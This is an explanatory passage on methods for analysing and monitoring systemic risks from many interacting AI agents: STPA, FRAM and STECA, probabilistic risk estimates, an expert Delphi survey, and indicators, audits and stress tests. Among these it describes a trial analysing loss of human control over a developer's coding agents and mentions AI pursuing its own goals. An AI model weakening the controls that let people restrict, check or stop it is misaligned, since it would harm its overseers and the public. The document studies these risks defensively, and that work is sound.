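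Suppose a fault halves the factory's output for 40 days. Hospitals still use 10,000 vials a day and the factory makes only 5,000, so warehouse stock falls by 5,000 a day. The warehouses hold 200,000 vials, just enough to last until the repair. The regulator does not know the stock will last, and on day 30, when 50,000 vials are left, it issues a warning. Within a minute, each of the 200 purchasing agents orders ten extra days' supply, which is 500 vials each and 100,000 in total.

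The suppliers' agents fill the orders as they arrive, so the first 100 hospitals to order get all their extra vials and the other 100 get none. After that, the suppliers have only the factory's 5,000 vials a day to send out, or 25 for each hospital. A hospital that missed out has 150 vials in its storeroom and uses 25 more a day than it receives, so it runs out after six days, four days before the repair. Each hospital that got the extra vials still has 400 on the day of the repair.

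If the regulator had issued the same warning on the first day, the warehouses could have filled every order and no hospital would have run out. Saying nothing would also have done no harm in this case. But if the repair had taken 60 days, silence would have left doctors with no time to plan. The old ten-day stocks would have protected even the hospitals that got no extra vials.

No agent broke down or disobeyed its owner. An FMEA of one purchasing agent would probably have listed ordering too little and ordering the wrong drug, but not the possibility that 200 agents would place sensible orders at the same moment.

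#### Loss scenarios

Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. The regulator could issue a warning late because the suppliers' reports were late, because an official misread them, or because a committee must approve every warning. Each cause needs a different remedy, since faster reports would not help if the committee were the problem.

The analyst also considers how a correct action could go wrong on its way to the people or systems it is meant for. The regulator might warn in time that doctors should use less of the drug, but the purchasing agents might treat the warning as a reason to buy more. The analyst asks how an attacker could cause the same problem, for instance by forging a warning.

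The analyst can then turn each unsafe action into a requirement. In this example, the regulator must not announce a shortage unless a limit on orders is already in place. That would prevent the rush without anyone having to predict how long the repair will take.

### Ordinary variation and gaps in a plan

Analysts use two related methods to look for problems that STPA may not make obvious. The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in 2012, covers harm that arises when everybody works normally. Normal work varies, so an official might check one report before lunch but leave another until the following week. The analyst looks for combinations of such variations that are dangerous together.

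The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects. For the function "issue a warning", the input is the suppliers' stock report and the output is the warning. A precondition is that enough committee members attend, the resource is the officials' time, the control is the written procedure, and the time aspect is the date of the next meeting. One function's output can be another's input or affect one of its other aspects, so a delay in one function can spread to others.

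Suppose suppliers report once a week, so a report can come up to seven days after a fault. An official takes two to nine days to check it, and the committee meets every 14 days. The average delay is 16 days, when the warehouses would still have 120,000 vials, enough to fill the rush of orders, and no hospital would run out. But if all three steps take their longest normal time, the delay is 30 days and half the hospitals run short. Everyone would still have met their deadline, so an inspection of any one step would find nothing wrong.

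*Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA), which Fleming set out in 2015, is a method for finding gaps in a plan before anyone puts it into practice. The analyst starts from a document that describes who should control what, then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each safety task, and whether controllers who share a task coordinate. If the ministry's plan stated only that "orders may be limited during a shortage", the analyst would note that it leaves out who sets the limit, what information they use and who ends it.

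### A trial of all three methods

Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA, STPA and FRAM to a generic company that develops advanced AI and uses its own AI agents to write code. They reconstructed this company from public sources, including the safety frameworks of leading developers, reports on particular models, and laws. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the changes these agents make in time to prevent serious harm.

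The STECA analysis combined these sources into a single description of how the company is supposed to control its AI. A first pass found about 50 places where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents generally gave more detail about technical safeguards than about who was responsible for them. A second pass compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

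The researchers found through STPA that a correct decision can come too late to help. Their FRAM analysis suggested that safeguards which work at first can weaken together through routine use, without any of them failing. They discarded some of their FRAM results. One scenario was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and another concerned only ordinary software quality management.

The three methods complemented one another. For example, Carlucci and colleagues used STECA to find missing responsibilities and FRAM to describe what could happen over time if nobody took them on. They suggest using STECA first, then STPA and then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel.

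The trial is better evidence that the methods can be used on AI companies than that the problems they found are real. A responsibility that no public document mentions may still belong to somebody inside the company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how people were supposed to work. They also had language models propose some of the scenarios, which may have affected what they considered. They did not rank the problems because they had no data on how often such problems occur.

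Unsurprisingly, tests of a model alone would not have revealed these findings, since such tests do not examine who is responsible for what. A more demanding trial of STPA would compare it with another method for studying organisations, using teams that work separately.

Carlucci and colleagues also limited their analysis to the company. They accept that society has more at stake than the developer does, and that a loss for the company, such as the theft of a model, could lead to greater harm outside it. But they thought that covering both the company and society would make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements. This choice is reasonable for their purpose, though it means that the trial did not test the methods on a case like the hospitals, where separate organisations harm one another's patients.

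### Different diagrams, crowded diagrams and missing controllers

Two analysts who study the same hospitals may draw different diagrams. One might include the suppliers in the system, while the other might treat them as part of its surroundings and never ask how their agents fill orders. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably have found a different set of hazards from the same sources, but they argue that all methods of this type require judgement and that these at least record it so others can check it.

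Leveson and Thomas add that errors about who controls whom usually matter little. If an analyst mistakes an instruction for feedback, she will not look for unsafe versions of it in the third step, but in the fourth she will still ask what happens if it is late or missing. This protects against mislabelling a link in the diagram, but not against leaving out the suppliers altogether. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them.

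The handbook describes the four types of unsafe action as "provably complete". As with Critch and Russell's tree, the analyst can still overlook individual actions. If she forgot that the regulator could limit orders, the table would have no row for that action.

Size is another difficulty. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, calls STPA "a very complex technique". If the analyst drew all 200 purchasing agents separately, she would have to fill in 800 boxes just to cover placing an order. Carlucci and colleagues kept their model simple because a full one, even for one company, would have been too dense to use.

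The handbook recommends grouping similar parts. Two or three pilots become a "flight crew", and the analyst adds detail later where it matters. She could likewise draw the purchasing agents as one box. But this can hide the danger, because one order for 500 vials looks harmless and the harm comes from 200 such orders arriving together. The analyst has to treat the group as something that can act, and ask what happens if "the purchasing agents" order 100,000 vials in a minute. She will do this only if she already suspects that the agents might act alike. A control diagram does not show how likely that is, which depends on shared models and correlated errors.

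Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at lower cost. They helped to develop the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. There is still little evidence on how well it works for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that STPA helped identify ways to lose control of AI, but only in a very simple arrangement. It also cites a 2025 study by Mylius, in which STPA found causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is an undemanding test, since a method with four steps should be able to outperform unstructured thinking.

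The most serious objection to tracing harm this way for AI used across a whole society is that there may be no controller at the top. Leveson and Thomas use air traffic to explain why one is needed. If every airline flew whenever it liked, too many planes would try to land in Chicago at five o'clock, so countries introduced air traffic control. The hospitals have a regulator that could play a similar role, but the 10,000 companies with payment agents do not. Hospitals in 30 countries competing for the same sedative would not have one either.

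Defenders of the approach have two replies. The first is that control includes much more than orders from an authority. Laws, insurance, professional culture and even self-interest can enforce constraints. *Engineering a Safer World* mentions one explanation of the financial crisis, that investment banks took more risks after going public because the losses now fell on shareholders who had little control over them. On this view, self-interest had been a safeguard, and the change in ownership removed it.

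This reply works less well for the late payments, where self-interest drives the harm. It also fits poorly with the handbook's advice on deciding who controls whom, which defines control as making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal and does not count mere influence. A market influences every company in it, but it does not have the goal of keeping small suppliers in business.

The other reply is that a missing controller is a useful finding. Carlucci and colleagues recorded absent controllers as results instead of filling the gaps with guesses. An analyst of the payment agents could do the same and specify what the missing controller would need, such as figures on how long companies take to pay and the power to set a maximum payment time. The companies and the government would still have to agree on who should have that power.

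## Can these risks be given numbers?

A government considering a maximum payment time, or a larger reserve for its power grid, has to weigh a known cost against a harm that may never happen. Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. The study broke an accident into smaller events, such as a pump failing to start, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities.

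Jackson and colleagues draw on this study for AI, but they say that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail before anyone switches it on, while nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system that thousands of companies use for different jobs. Several groups have therefore tried to adapt the older methods.

### Bands, scenarios and networks

Suppose criminals email fake invoices to companies that use the payment agent, and an analyst wants to know how much money the companies will lose.

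The quickest way to put numbers on these risks is to choose from ranges, or *bands*. In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, the assessor finds pathways to harm through aspect-oriented hazard analysis, picks a band for how likely and how severe each harm is, and records her assumptions and doubts. With invented bands, she might judge that companies pay between 1% and 10% of fake invoices and lose between €10,000 and €100,000 on each one they pay. If criminals send 100,000 fake invoices a year, the total annual loss is between €10 million and €1 billion.

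That range is very wide, but the method needs only written scales and an informed assessor. It doesn't need a history of failures, so it can cover dangers that nobody has measured. The assessor must use her own judgement to account for any dependence between the steps. If she forgets that two safeguards could fail for the same reason, no calculation will reveal the mistake.

A *scenario estimate* needs more data. Malcolm Murray and others at SaferAI, a research non-profit, published one method in 2025. The analyst multiplies three quantities: how often somebody starts an attack, the chance that the attack gets through every step, and the damage if it does. She begins with historical data, then estimates how much AI adds. Suppose criminals used to send 50,000 fake invoices a year, and companies paid 1% of them at an average of €20,000, for an annual loss of €10 million. If AI lets the criminals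 send 100,000 invoices, and makes the invoices convincing enough for companies to pay 2% of them, the loss rises to €40 million.

Nobody knows the new figures exactly, so experts look at how well AI models perform on relevant tests and give a range for each figure. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This gives the analyst a spread of possible losses instead of a single number. When Steve Barrett and others applied the method to cyberattacks, they found that AI raised the risk across different types of attack. In some cases it gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part.

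Jackson and colleagues find problems with every kind of data used to estimate these risks. Capability tests do not measure risk, and incident reports rarely record which AI tools the attackers used. As criminals adopt AI, there will be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline. Experts who understand both the crime and the technology are scarce. Some researchers have asked language models to take the experts' place, but this uses the technology being assessed to estimate its own danger.

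A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Krystal Jackson, the lead author of the review, has proposed such a network with another team to estimate the chance that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold that requires action, such as pausing a model's deployment. The diagram includes both the attackers' abilities and the defenders' safeguards.

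An analyst can build a network from the same tests, incident reports and expert judgements as a scenario estimate, but may need many more probabilities. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. But a network lets the analyst represent dependence directly, by drawing arrows from one cause to several effects.

### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

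Companies have every invoice checked twice to stop the fraud. Each check misses one fake invoice in 100. If the two checks' errors are independent, both checks miss one fake invoice in 10,000 (100 × 100).

But suppose that both checks run on the same AI model, and that a tenth of each check's misses come from a weakness they share, such as a style of forged letterhead that always fools the model. Both checks then miss a fake for this reason with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The other misses, with a probability of about 0.009 for each check, are still independent. So:

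P(both miss) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

This is about 1 in 900. It corresponds to a correlation ρ of only about 0.1 in the formula for the average error. With 100,000 fake invoices a year, about 108 get through instead of 10.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
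| 10% | about 1 in 900 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 200 |

The last column assumes that the shared weakness causes all three checks to miss. A company that believed the checks failed independently would expect a third check to make it a hundred times safer. But if a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the third check makes almost no difference.

A scenario estimate can get this right if the probability for the second check is conditional on the first having failed. That probability is about 11%, not 1%. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence. They think this assumption is seldom justified, because an AI model's abilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. Estimating every such link is laborious, since five quantities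 form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

In a Bayesian network, the analyst would add the shared weakness as a cause of both misses. She could also use the network to infer the cause of a failure. If a fake invoice gets past both checks, the probability that the shared weakness was responsible is 0.001/0.00108, or more than 90%. Even one such failure would therefore be a good reason to move one of the checks to a different model.

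Neither method supplies the figure of a tenth, so somebody has to measure it. The companies could do this by giving both checks the same 10,000 fake invoices. Each check would miss about 100. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss about one of the same invoices. If a tenth of the misses had a common cause, both would miss about 11.

### What 272 experts estimated

For many risks there is nothing comparable to test, so researchers ask experts for their judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

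The experts considered the 24 types of risk in Slattery and colleagues' repository. Each of them estimated severity only for the types they claimed to know about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* gives the question they answered: how likely was each of five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, assuming "business as usual"? This meant that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards specific to AI. The experts divided 100 points among the levels, which had definitions for ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten were:

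| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic suppression of voters |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
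| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

No level on this scale covers a loss of $50 billion. The researchers originally set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, so one catastrophic kind of harm was enough for the whole risk to be rated catastrophic.

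On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed that governments and organisations took cost-effective measures against the risks, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

Multi-agent risks, which include collusion and cascading failures, ranked outside the five most severe and outside the five that stayed above 10% with cost-effective measures. This is only weak evidence that they matter less. The top five had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so small differences decided the order. The top five also included competition between developers and the concentration of power, which both depend on interactions among many organisations.

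The severity score can also be the same for very different risks. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score is an average of the five severity levels, numbered from 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, as does a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. Kaplan and Garrick warned about this loss of information when they objected to "probability times consequence".

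IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes an expert who feared that nobody could audit 100 or 200 linked agents spread across the United States, Europe and Asia. An expert with that worry might give multi-agent risks a high probability because they are hard to understand, while another might give them a low one because there are few examples. The study also collected written explanations because the points alone would not show these reasons.

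### How much weight the estimates can bear

The experts' overall expectations clustered around "substantial" harm, but they disagreed most about the chance of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also found more disagreement about risks without precedent, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

An average can hide a split among experts. The study's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, and it would have been the same if half the experts had said 1% and the other half 42%. The 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 26% shows how precisely the study measured that average, so individual experts' estimates could be far outside it.

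The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert judged the dangers they had chosen to study. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.

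Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But they defined catastrophe more strictly, with one requiring about 800 million deaths, so this comparison cannot show how much too high the Delphi figures are. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. Even so, a risk estimated at about 10% could really be near 1%.

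The categories overlap too. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the event would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Readers therefore cannot combine the 18 figures into a total. If each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 described the same event, the chance would be 10%. The researchers did not ask for the combined chance, and they expect catastrophes from different risks to be correlated.

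This also makes the estimates hard to check. Suppose 2030 ends without a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, that outcome had only a 15% chance, and the experts would look too pessimistic. If the risks overlapped completely, it had a 90% chance, and we would learn very little from it. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what the panel believed, not as measured frequencies.

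News reports can easily leave out such cautions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing mass harm "that could kill millions". The study's definition also included a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths.

### Harms without an attack to count

Jackson and colleagues based their 2026 review partly on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The review focuses on cyberattacks, misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and part of the risk of losing control of AI. Even for these risks, they describe quantitative modelling as a young field. The review leaves out unemployment and biased algorithms, although some of its questions may apply to them.

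Researchers may be working on risks that a single review leaves out. Nagaraj and Lee, for example, give formulas for cascades, though all their numbers are illustrative. But harms that build up across a society have attracted much less quantitative work, and the methods suit them poorly.

A SaferAI estimate begins with how often somebody starts an attack, but the late-payment squeeze has no attack and no first event. A standard Bayesian network doesn't fit either, because its arrows cannot run in a circle, as the furniture maker's late payments do. An analyst could draw a separate copy of each company for every month, but each copy would need its own probabilities. Expert panels have a related difficulty. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people can more easily imagine a security disaster reaching a threshold than a gradual social change doing so.

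Analysts can still put numbers on some of these harms by estimating how many people or firms could withstand them. Once every payment agent waits until day 44, suppliers will almost certainly be paid late, but it is uncertain how many can survive the wait. Suppose a country has 50,000 small suppliers that each need an extra €47,000, and 4% of them have neither the cash nor a bank that will lend it. Then 2,000 could go bankrupt. A survey of suppliers' savings would improve this estimate more than another panel of AI experts.

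If companies respond to one another's difficulties, the analyst could simulate those responses using *agent-based modelling*. Jackson and colleagues mention this approach as one alternative to risk models that describe a single moment. It would be much harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, because researchers do not yet know where the tipping points are or what to measure to find them.

### Do rough numbers help or mislead?

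Critics of numerical estimates can point to several problems discussed at the workshop. A detailed model built on poor data gives a false sense of accuracy, because small changes in its assumptions can produce very different results. Most models also cover only a few scenarios, so their total is a minimum, and an official who took it for the whole risk would prepare for too little. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check a model against.

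Researchers can check some parts of a risk model separately. For example, they can measure in an experiment how much an AI model helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the figure in the risk model. That would not validate the figures for later steps, such as how well a company's defenders respond.

Supporters of estimation reply that officials have to make decisions even without numbers. Jackson and colleagues say the aim is to give officials enough information to decide reasonably, since perfect prediction is impossible. Building a risk model can also expose missing evidence and hidden assumptions before anyone fills in a probability.

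Numbers also allow comparisons with other dangers. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks and require action. The comparison is a good reason to investigate these risks urgently, but it doesn't make the 10% estimate more reliable. A legal limit would need a firmer basis than the average opinion of a panel.

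Many workshop participants favoured using several risk models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but rank the same safeguard as the most effective at preventing it. Jackson and colleagues argue that this agreement can matter more to a decision than the exact amount of damage. The agreement deserves less trust if both modelling teams relied on the same experts and tests, because their models could then share an error.

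Whether a rough number is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose the companies could run their second invoice check on a different AI model for an extra €500,000 a year in total, and this would cut the share of misses with a common cause from 10% to 1%. About 20 fake invoices would get through each year instead of 108. At €20,000 each, the companies would avoid losing almost €1.8 million a year. If the original share was 5%, they would still avoid losing nearly €800,000, which is more than the extra cost, so they can go ahead without knowing the exact share.

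The electricity reserve is a harder case. Suppose that extra capacity costs €100 million a year and would prevent a blackout that costs €10 billion. The capacity pays for itself if the chance of that blackout is above 1% a year. If credible estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, averaging them would hide the disagreement. The analyst can instead look for the assumptions that move the estimate above or below 1%, such as how many home batteries the trading agents control and whether all the agents would start charging them at the same price. Each of the 40 trading companies could report its part of the answer.

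## What must be watched once the systems are in use, and who does it?

The number of home batteries that the 40 electricity traders control this month will be out of date by next year. A blackout estimate that relied on it would then be wrong, even though nobody made a mistake. Somebody has to know which facts a threat model depends on, notice when they change, and have the power to respond. A security engineer can do this inside one company, but often nobody has that role when a threat comes from thousands of companies at once.

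### Keeping a list of assumptions

Jackson and colleagues suggest that analysts record each assumption behind a risk model, along with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. When new information arrives, such as an incident report or a log of how criminals use an AI model, the analysts can then see which assumptions it may have overturned. This is more manageable than checking the whole risk model, which nobody can test against past AI catastrophes.

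The furniture maker's threat model listed two clerks as a safeguard long after they had moved to other jobs. A better entry would pair the assumption with an *indicator*, a measurement that changes if the assumption stops being true, and a *trigger*, the value at which somebody must review the model. For example, the assumption might be that two clerks can make the 20 most urgent payments by hand within a day. The evidence is a drill held in March, the indicator is the time the next drill takes, and the trigger is eight working hours. The finance manager is responsible for the review. If the company waited for a real outage to test the assumption, it would discover the problem when it most needed the clerks.

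Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues disagreed on how often to update a risk model, but most agreed that analysts should update it when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. A much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result would be a good reason to update. Analysts who only follow a schedule may react too slowly to rapid changes and waste effort when nothing has changed.

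A trigger must also leave enough time to act. Suppose the banks could lend to at most half of the 10,000 companies with payment agents in the same week, so no more than 50% of the companies should depend on one model. The share that does is growing by two percentage points a month. Figures reach the regulator three months late, and companies need six months to switch to another model. The share will grow by 18 points in those nine months, so:

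trigger = limit − monthly growth × (reporting delay + time to act) = 50 − 2 × (3 + 6) = 32%

If the regulator waited until the reports showed 50%, the true share would already be 56%, and it would reach 68% before the companies had switched. Cutting the reporting delay from three months to one would let the regulator wait longer, until the reports showed 36%.

### Indicators for business payments

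The table gives indicators for payments between companies. The triggers are invented.

| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Who has the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most companies could still pay if one model failed. | Share of companies whose payment agent runs on the most widely used model | 32% | The firms that sell the agents |
| A second invoice check catches what the first one misses. | Fake invoices that both checks miss, out of 10,000 test invoices | 4 | Whoever runs the test |
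| A person sees most payments before the money moves. | Share of payments where one agent sends the invoice and another pays it without human approval | 50% | Banks and invoicing-software firms, each in part |
| Staff can take over if the agents stop. | Time needed to make urgent payments by hand in a drill | 1 working day | Each company |
| Suppliers get their money around day 30. | Average time between invoice and payment | 33 days | Banks and credit agencies |

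The last row would reveal the late-payment squeeze. If the agents delayed payments by one more day each month, the average would pass 33 days in the fourth month, ten months before it reached 44 days. In that fourth month, a supplier would be waiting only four extra days, and the government could still set a maximum payment time before anybody went bankrupt.

The volume of payments between agents shows how far a mistake could spread before a person had a chance to stop it. It is a different kind of indicator because a high volume is not harmful in itself. It is also hard to measure, since a bank sees the payment but may not know whether a person or an agent made it.

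An analyst should read the rows together. The share of companies on the most popular model could fall because half of those companies had moved to a rival model with the same weaknesses. The first indicator would improve while the danger stayed the same, and only the test of shared errors would show this.

Regulators already recommend indicators, but for one system at a time. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to monitoring high-risk systems after release. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide covers tools that collect indicators, store them and raise an alert when they change suddenly, for example because a model's training data are out of date. A provider that followed the guide could learn that its own payment agent had begun to misread invoices, but not how many other providers' agents relied on the same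 model.

Incidents are also evidence about the assumptions. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 payment agents stop one morning and are all working again by lunchtime. Independent failures would almost never stop more than 30 agents in one day, so the incident shows that the assumption of independence is wrong, even though no supplier goes bankrupt. The companies might repair the fault and forget about it, but the analyst should look for everything else that depended on that assumption, including the emergency loans and the second invoice check.

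### Correlation audits

A *correlation audit* would measure how often systems already in use make the same mistakes. To audit payment agents, an auditor could give the same test invoices, some of them fake, to every product on the market and compare the errors. The auditor has to test each product only once, so 50 tests are enough to compare all 1,225 pairs of 50 products.

The number of test invoices matters more. In a test of 10,000 fake invoices, two independent checks that each miss 1% would both miss about one. They would share four or more misses by chance only about 2% of the time, which is why the table sets the trigger at four. If a tenth of each check's misses had a common cause, the test would almost certainly reach the trigger. But if only 1% did, there would be about two shared misses on average, and the test would reach the trigger only about one time in seven. Finding such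 a small overlap would take many more invoices.

The auditor would have to test the agents with the instructions and sources of information that companies usually give them. Two agents that run on different models but look up bank details in the same faulty register could seem independent in a laboratory and then fail together in use. She would also have to keep the test invoices secret, so that developers could not train their models on them, and repeat the audit after major updates.

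Researchers have compared models' errors on public tests, but regular audits of the products a whole sector uses seem to be only an idea so far.

### Stress tests

Financial supervisors already run *stress tests* on banks. They describe a severe crisis, such as a fall in house prices together with high unemployment, and each bank works out whether it would have enough capital to survive. A supervisor could run similar tests on AI agents.

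Suppose the supervisor asks all 10,000 companies what they would do if the most popular payment model stopped for a week. The outage would stop the agents at 4,000 of them. Each of these companies replies that it would borrow €50,000 until its agents were working again, and that its bank has agreed to lend it the money, so every company passes on paper.

Together, though, they need €200 million. The banks tell the supervisor that they could lend only €120 million in one week, so 1,600 companies would get nothing and miss their payments. If each company that misses its payments causes an average of 0.5 others to do the same, the cascade formula gives a total of 3,200. The real number would be somewhat lower, because the formula would count some companies twice. No company could have found this problem alone, since it appears only when somebody adds up the answers.

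A stress test covers only the crisis that the supervisor has thought of. It also relies on companies knowing what they would do, and a company that has never tried to pay its bills by hand may overestimate how well it would cope. Drills would make its answers more reliable. The supervisor could also run copies of the agents through a simulated crisis, which might reveal reactions that their owners did not expect, such as every agent trying to collect debts on the same day.

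Stress tests are standard for banks' capital. Using them on a whole sector's AI agents is still a proposal, although governments have begun planning some of the groundwork.

### Resilience and the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has set up a Societal Resilience Team to monitor how organisations and individuals use advanced AI and to advise ministers on the risks. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities:

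- **Overreliance on AI for critical decisions**, for example in energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications.
- **Emotional dependence** on AI companions, especially among young people.
- **Fraud and other crime** that AI makes easier.
- **Financial instability** caused by AI agents whose decisions affect one another.

The team plans to map which sectors and users rely on AI and for which tasks, including uses employers have not approved. It also wants to study how harm to individuals could grow into a wider crisis, develop indicators, and stress-test possible remedies. It funds outside researchers to work on the same questions.

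These plans cover much of what the payments table would need. But the announcement sets out aims, not results, and AISI admits it has little reliable data on how people use advanced AI in different sectors. The team also concentrates on harms it thinks it can track. That is sensible for a new team, but it could lead researchers to neglect slow changes such as gradual disempowerment, which are harder to measure than fraud.

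A warning is of little use unless somebody can act on it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what governments and companies can do without changing the AI itself. They can make a harmful use less likely (*avoidance*), reduce the chance that it does damage (*defence*), or limit the consequences afterwards (*remedy*). For the late payments, a legal maximum payment time would be avoidance, larger cash reserves at small suppliers would be defence, and emergency loans would be a remedy.

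Bernardi and colleagues argue that such measures will become more important as AI gets cheaper to develop. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing power. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. As the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to maintain a safeguard that needs all of them to cooperate. A supplier's cash reserve works whichever model its customers use. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to generate ideas and make no claim about which measures are worth the cost.

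### What the EU asks of model developers

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed published commitments on keeping threat models up to date. CSET dates the code's release to 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the AI Act.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page, commits developers of the most advanced models to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and use them in "systemic risk modelling" with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". They must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but a qualitative score such as "moderate" is enough. The Code does not define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on it. Two developers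 could therefore both claim to meet this commitment, one with a detailed Bayesian network and the other with a few pages of prose.

The commitments on updating are more specific. A developer must choose and justify trigger points for repeating simple tests, and growth in the number of users can be one of them. It must also reassess its whole safety framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework no longer works. One such reason is a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one. A developer should therefore also learn from its competitors' accidents, which is useful if their models share weaknesses.

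After release, the developer must gather information about what the model can do and what effects it has. The Code suggests methods such as anonymous reporting channels, talks with affected groups, and monitoring of public forums. Developers usually also have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

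These commitments could produce a good list of assumptions about one model. They would be less useful for the payments table, because a developer could keep every promise in the Code and still not know how many companies used its competitors' models. The Code encourages developers to share information with one another and with the firms that build products on their models, but it has no provision for combining that information to describe a whole sector.

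It also covers few companies. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter say they assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the systemic risk obligations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. They want the European Commission to keep the obligations focused on the most advanced models. That would let regulators concentrate on the largest dangers from a single model, but it would not cover cascades among ordinary models.

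Jackson and colleagues discuss no US law that covers risk modelling in this much detail. They name California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, among the frameworks that call for frontier developers to assess systemic risks but leave most of the methods undefined.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise products on the market. The European Commission says the aims include detecting risks early and enabling quick action. According to the law firm Jones Walker (2025), providers have between two and 15 days to report, depending on the incident's type and severity.

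The Future of Life Institute's *Sharing of information on serious incidents* page gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 takes effect. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed the rules that define them. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. Until then, Article 73 seems likely to produce few reports.

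#### One system and one event

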